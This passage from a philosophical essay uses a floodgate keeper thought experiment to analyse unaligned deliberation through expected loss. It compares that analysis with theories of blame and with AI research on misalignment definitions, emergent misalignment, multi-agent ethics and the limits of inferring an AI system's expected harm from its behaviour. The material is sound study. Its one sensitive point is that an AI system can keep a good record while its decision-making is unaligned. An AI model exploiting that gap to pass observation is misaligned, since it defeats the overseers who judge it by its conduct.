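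| indifference: she understands the siren and ignores it | 34.6 | a reason that matters to her, or another keeper |
| weakness of will: she means to heed the siren but gets out of bed only half the time | 17.3 | something that gets her out of bed |

The ignorant keeper's excess loss is zero if we calculate it with the probabilities she could have reached on her evidence, not the true frequency of rain. If a notice on the gatehouse wall explains the siren, she could have read it and acted on it, so her excess loss is almost as large as the indifferent keeper's.

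The weak-willed keeper opens her gate on 6.75% of nights, which adds 2.7 to her expected loss, and has a flood on 3%, which adds 30, for a total of 32.7. Whether her deliberation is unaligned depends on whether she could do better. If nothing she could do would get her out of bed more often, her case is one of incapacity. But if she could put the siren beside her bed at a burden of 1 a night, and it would always get her up, she could reduce her expected loss to 16.4.

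The same excess loss can have different causes. A keeper who cares deeply about the valley might conclude that the siren isn't worth heeding because seven warnings in ten are false, overlooking how much worse a flood is than a wasted opening. Her excess loss is 34.6, the same as the indifferent keeper's.

### Which ways of deciding are open?

A way of deciding is open to the keeper only if it relies on information she has or could get. If *D* contained every imaginable way of deciding, it would include opening the gate on exactly the nights of heavy rain. This would lose only 2 a night, so even the keeper who heeds the siren would have an excess loss of 13.4. But she can't open the gate on exactly those nights without knowing when heavy rain will come.

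Suppose the gatehouse also has a gauge that shows exactly when the river is dangerous, and checking it has a burden of 1. A keeper who checked it every night would lose 3 a night. Relying on the siren alone is then unaligned by 12.4, although it was the best way to decide when there was no gauge.

Even if determinism is true, *D* can contain ways of deciding other than the one the agent was going to use, because we can ask what would have happened if her deliberation had gone differently, as we did with a single choice, without changing her past. If *D* contained only the way she was going to use, nobody's deliberation would ever be unaligned. Malmgren's idea of direct deliberative leverage suggests that a way of deciding is open to the keeper if concluding that she should adopt it would lead her to intend to, and if she would then be able to carry it out. By this test, the indifferent keeper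 could have decided in a way that heeded the siren, since only her not caring stops her. If not caring closed off that alternative, her indifference would excuse her.

An agent with few options can have an excess loss of 0 and still do a lot of damage. A deaf keeper with no gauge can only open her gate every night or never, so the best she can do is lose 40 a night. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that the risk remaining after people have used every available safety measure on an AI system isn't automatically acceptable. The risk must be limited and justified, and its assessment must remain open to revision. The floods that the siren misses could meet these conditions, since they happen one night in 100 and preventing them by opening the gate every night would raise the expected loss by 24.6. But if the climate changed and heavy rain came on more than about 16% of nights, opening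 the gate every night would become the better rule.

Two agents can also have options together that neither has alone. In the both-gates case, neither keeper's deliberation is unaligned if each rightly expects the other to stay at home, yet on a dangerous night they lose 1,000 when they could have lost 80. Großmann says that alignment "does not compose", and cites a study in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single systems but did worse on ethical criteria. As Großmann acknowledges, the study doesn't show that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the keepers are a clearer example.

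### Whose losses count?

The formula doesn't settle whose losses to include, and each of the three ways of deciding is best by some standard.

| Losses that count | Never open | Always open | Heed the siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| the keeper's own | 0 | 40 | 5.4 |
| the farmers' | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| everyone's | 50 | 40 | 15.4 |

The indifferent keeper decides perfectly if only her own losses count. To call her deliberation unaligned, we must also claim that the farmers' losses matter morally.

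Definitions of AI misalignment differ partly for this reason. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and arises from problems with a system's objectives. Leonard Dung calls a system misaligned if its goals don't match the intended ones. If somebody built a system to flood the valley and it did so as intended, it wouldn't be misaligned on Carlsmith's definition or Dung's, but its deliberation would be unaligned by the standard of everyone's losses.

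Rules don't provide a reliable standard either. *Follow the Norm* (2026) points out that an agent can do harm by following a norm or do good by breaking one. A rigidly honest AI system might disclose private information, while one that breaks a norm of loyalty by reporting fraud might do good. For its own experiments, the paper reserves "misalignment" for cases where a system breaks a norm, does harm and justifies itself by self-interest. A keeper who lets the valley flood because of the Sunday custom wouldn't count as misaligned in this sense, since she follows the norm, but her deliberation can still be unaligned under the definition by expected loss.

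Even an agreed standard can change. Großmann argues that human values vary between people and over time, and that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. Suppose a keeper spends years telling the farmers that floods are good for the soil, until they stop minding. By their new standard she has done little harm, though their homes flood as much as before. We could judge her by the standard they held before she influenced them, but that would give the wrong answer if she had persuaded them of something true, such as that they should also care about the people downstream. We need a way to tell persuasion from manipulation, which expected loss doesn't provide.

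### Is the fault in the agent's will?

Other accounts place the fault in how much the agent cares. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, start from the idea that people are blameworthy for something if their poor quality of will caused it. A poor quality of will can be malice or caring less than morality requires. The account also covers things people don't choose to do, such as forgetting a best friend's birthday because they don't care enough.

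They add two refinements. First, people are blameworthy for one thing happening rather than something better. If Sally looks at her phone while cooking a chili and leaves out some ingredients, she can be blameworthy for the chili being merely good rather than better. Second, the lack of care must concern what makes the result worse. Suppose Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window to upset them, and the shock gives the husband a fatal heart attack. She is blameworthy for breaking the window and upsetting them, but not for his death if she cared as she should about whether he lived.

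Gunnemyr and Touborg compare the agent's actual will with the least that morality requires, not with a saint's will. Expected loss sets a higher standard, because it compares the agent with the best way she could decide. If opening the gate were a burden of 290, heeding the siren would still be best, though it would save only 0.85 a night. Few people would say that a keeper must give up 290 at every warning to spare others an average loss of 296, so unaligned deliberation is not always wrong.

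Their account of causation has two parts. A process must connect the poor will to the outcome, through links much like those the NESS test identifies, and the poor will must have made the outcome more secure. An outcome is more secure the more things would have had to be different to prevent it. Suppose neither keeper in the both-gates case cared enough about the valley. Both would have had to care more to keep it dry. If the east keeper had cared enough, only the west keeper would have had to care more. The east keeper's lack of care therefore made the flood more secure, and she is blameworthy for it. The west keeper is blameworthy for the same reason.

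Gunnemyr and Touborg give a similar case, in which three boat owners use a paint that destroys a lake's ecosystem. The lake would have survived if any two had switched to a safer paint. Ann, one of the three, might argue that her lack of care didn't matter because the others didn't care either, but this treats their indifference as fixed. Gunnemyr and Touborg argue that when we judge blame, we have to consider the possibility that each of the three cared enough.

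This helps explain a difference that Sartorio left unexplained, between a colleague who sits idle and a button that sticks. If the west gate has rusted shut, the valley floods however much anyone cares that night, so the east keeper's indifference doesn't make the flood any more secure. The explanation is incomplete, because Gunnemyr and Touborg allow that other possibilities may be relevant. If we count the possibility that the gate hadn't rusted as relevant, she becomes blameworthy again.

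Poor will and unaligned deliberation can each occur without the other. The keeper who ignores the siren because of its false alarms loses 34.6 a night more than she needs to, but she cares about the farmers. On a quality-of-will account, she is blameworthy only if she miscalculated because she didn't care enough to check. Another keeper might care nothing for the farmers but heed the siren because they pay her. Her excess loss is 0 as long as they pay, but it rises to about 3.5 if they fail to pay her on one night in ten and she then leaves the gate shut. Expected loss can thus reveal a poor will, but only if we include the situations in which that will would affect what the keeper does.

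Some AI research also uses a definition close to quality of will. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) counts a language model's answers as misaligned if they show malicious intent to harm or control people, or promote illegal or unethical acts. A system that flooded the valley through bad arithmetic alone would not be misaligned by this definition.

Quality of will seems the better guide to whether the farmers should resent a keeper, because they have little reason to resent someone who was trying to protect them. Her expected loss matters more when deciding whether to leave her in charge of the gate.

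### Talbert's objection to blame for outcomes

Talbert (2024) argues in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* that causing a bad outcome never makes anyone more blameworthy. Blame involves resentment, which is a response to moral disregard, and neither a bad outcome nor causing it is itself disregard. He accepts that we can call someone "blameworthy for" a death in a weak sense, meaning that their objectionable motives led to it, but he denies that the death adds to the blame they deserve. This is compatible with Gunnemyr and Touborg's account because that account concerns what people are blameworthy for, not how blameworthy they are.

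One of Talbert's arguments uses two pairs of assassins described by Sara Bernstein. In the first pair, either shot alone would have killed the victim, just as either shut gate alone would have caused the flood in the both-gates case. In the second, the victim is hardier and both shots were necessary, as both shut gates were in the either-gate case. Bernstein suggests that an assassin's moral responsibility is proportional to their causal contribution. But which pair contributed more depends on the theory of causation. Each assassin contributes more when one shot is enough if causes transfer energy, but more when both are needed if causes make a difference. Talbert finds it strange that we would have to settle this before knowing how much to resent the assassins, when we already know all about their motives.

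Another of Bernstein's cases illustrates the difference between incapacity and indifference. Jane has one bullet left and could save any one of four soldiers, but she can't bring herself to choose, and all four die. Bernstein thinks Jane's blameworthiness is indeterminate because it is indeterminate which death she caused. Talbert thinks her blameworthiness depends on why she didn't shoot. If an undiagnosed compulsive disorder kept her from ending her deliberation, she may deserve very little blame. If she didn't care about the soldiers, she deserves much more, even though it is just as indeterminate which death she caused.

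Gerald Lang replies to such arguments by claiming that outcomes can make the intention itself worse. Suppose Dylan and Akira each press one of two buttons at random, knowing that either will injure innocent people. Dylan's button kills ten people, while Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang concludes that Dylan's intention was worse. Talbert agrees that Dylan's intention was more regrettable, but denies that it showed greater disregard for others. Talbert seems right, since both made the same decision on the same information, and the expected losses from their choices were equal.

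Robert Hartman and John Greco defend blame for outcomes differently. They argue that a drunk driver who kills someone is no worse a person than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, but has a worse moral record. Talbert accepts the distinction and asks why a worse record should justify more resentment. He admits that people blame those who cause harm more than his view can justify. He explains this partly by saying that people tend to see disregard where there was none, especially after something terrible has happened. If he is right, the farmers may resent a keeper who relied on the siren's silence as if she had ignored its alarm.

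The argument doesn't refute the structural thesis, because the thesis concerns outcome responsibility rather than blame. Talbert allows that people may be responsible for outcomes they knowingly caused, and that this may give them a duty to compensate the victims. If two people act maliciously and only one of them injures someone, he thinks it reasonable for that person to pay, even if only luck made the difference. He also says that responsibility for outcomes will usually have little practical significance, which is hard to accept when a valley needs 1,000 units of repairs and somebody has to pay for them.

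### Measures of harm in AI research

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study what an observer can learn about an AI system's beliefs by watching what it does. They define two measures of the harm that a system expects from a decision. Let *Y* be 1 if things turn out well and 0 if they turn out badly. The counterfactual harm of decision *d*₁, compared with a baseline decision *d*₀ in situation *c*, is

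E[max(0, *Y* under *d*₀ − *Y* under *d*₁) | *c*]

E stands for the average according to the system's own model of the world. With only two possible outcomes, the formula gives the probability that the outcome would be good under the baseline and bad under the decision. If the keeper leaves the gate shut when the siren sounds, the counterfactual harm is about 0.30 compared with opening it.

The causal measure is the probability that the other decision would have caused harm, given that the agent took the baseline decision and no harm followed. For the keeper, this is also about 0.30. The measures differ if the gate is faulty and opening it prevents only half the floods. The counterfactual harm of leaving it shut is then about 0.15. The causal harm is slightly higher, about 0.17, because this measure excludes the nights on which the valley would have flooded even with the gate open.

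Both measures depend on the baseline. If the baseline is leaving the gate shut, a keeper who never opens it does no counterfactual harm, however often the valley floods. Expected loss avoids this result by comparing how she decides with the best way of deciding available to her, but we then have to specify which ways are available.

Benefits also don't cancel harms under the counterfactual measure. Suppose workmen re-dig the channel so that opening the gate prevents a flood on 5% of nights but causes one on another 2%. Opening the gate now has a counterfactual harm of 0.02 compared with leaving it shut, even though it reduces the number of floods overall. Someone whose house floods because the gate was open may well complain, and a measure of total loss would not reflect that complaint.

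The measures use the agent's own model, so a keeper who is certain that no rain will come has an expected harm of zero, even if she should have expected rain. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can put bounds on how much harm a system expects to do but can't in general work out the exact amount, even if the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observed it.

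Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has accurately learned how each affects patients. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the system fit everything observers have seen. Under one, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first would succeed for 80% and the second for 40%. The observers therefore can't tell which treatment the system would choose.

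An agent whose deliberation is unaligned can likewise have a good record as long as conditions stay the same. Bellot and colleagues show that observing a system in several environments narrows the range of models it might have. An inspector would learn more about how a keeper decides by changing the siren or the channel than by watching her for another hundred ordinary nights.
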